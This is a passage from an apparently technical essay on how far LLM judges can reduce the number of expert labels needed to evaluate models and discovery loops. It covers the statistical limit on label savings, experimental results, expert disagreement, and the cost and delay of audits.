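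Suppose 90 of a model's 100 outputs are correct, and the judge rejects five of the correct ones and accepts five of the ten wrong ones. The judge is then right 90% of the time, as often as the model is, but ρ² is only 0.20, so using the judge saves a fifth of the labels. A judge that accepted everything would also be right 90% of the time but would save no labels.

The theorem assumes that labels and verdicts are simply right or wrong, that the labelled outputs are a uniform random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. It doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the individual question. Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for this method of estimation. In their experiments with right-or-wrong verdicts, using a judge could save more than half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When they sampled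 by band, adding a judge also rarely saved more than half.

The theorem also applies to a discovery loop, but with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped, because a judge there is usually right more often than the generator succeeds. When most candidates are bad, the limit applies to any judge that is right no more often than a rule that rejects everything. The verifier from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 2% of candidates correct, is right 94.9% of the time, while rejecting everything would be right 98% of the time. It can save about 23% of the labels needed to measure average quality. The theorem limits only this kind of measurement, and the verifier is still very useful for selection, since 27% of the candidates it accepts are correct, compared with 2% of all candidates.

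In practice, using a judge may save fewer labels or even require more. Choi and colleagues tested 56 combinations of a judge and an evaluated model on exam questions, using the correction formula that Li warns against carrying over. Only six would have saved labels, even under ideal conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. Li found that adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5% when comparing two versions of an agent.

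### Disagreement, cost and delay

Expert labels are least reliable at the top of the scale, where this plan most depends on them. The two NeurIPS committees agreed much less about which papers deserved honours than about which to accept. If each expert label is wrong 10% of the time, a judge that makes no mistakes will appear to make about three mistakes among 30 winners, and will match every label only 4% of the time. With three experts per winner and a majority vote, the error rate of the labels falls to about 3%, provided the experts' mistakes are independent. That takes 90 ratings for 30 winners, which is practical only because there are so few winners.

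The time an audit takes depends mainly on what counts as a label. If an expert can check a proof in an hour, auditing 100 candidates takes 100 hours per round. If each label requires a 103-hour project like those in the Stanford study, the same audit takes 10,300 hours. Developers might then test only the ten winners and ten candidates from lower bands, but this would still take about 2,060 hours and would detect only a large difference between the two groups.

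Experimental results also arrive late. A loop can finish dozens of rounds before a laboratory has tested the first winners, and by then the search has moved on to other candidates. Experts can provide quick ratings in the meantime, but in the Stanford study the ratings of AI ideas before and after execution were almost unrelated. Developers therefore need to test some winners fully to find out whether quick ratings predict results in their field. They should also save the candidates from every round so that, if the late results are bad, they can restart the search from the last round whose winners tested well.
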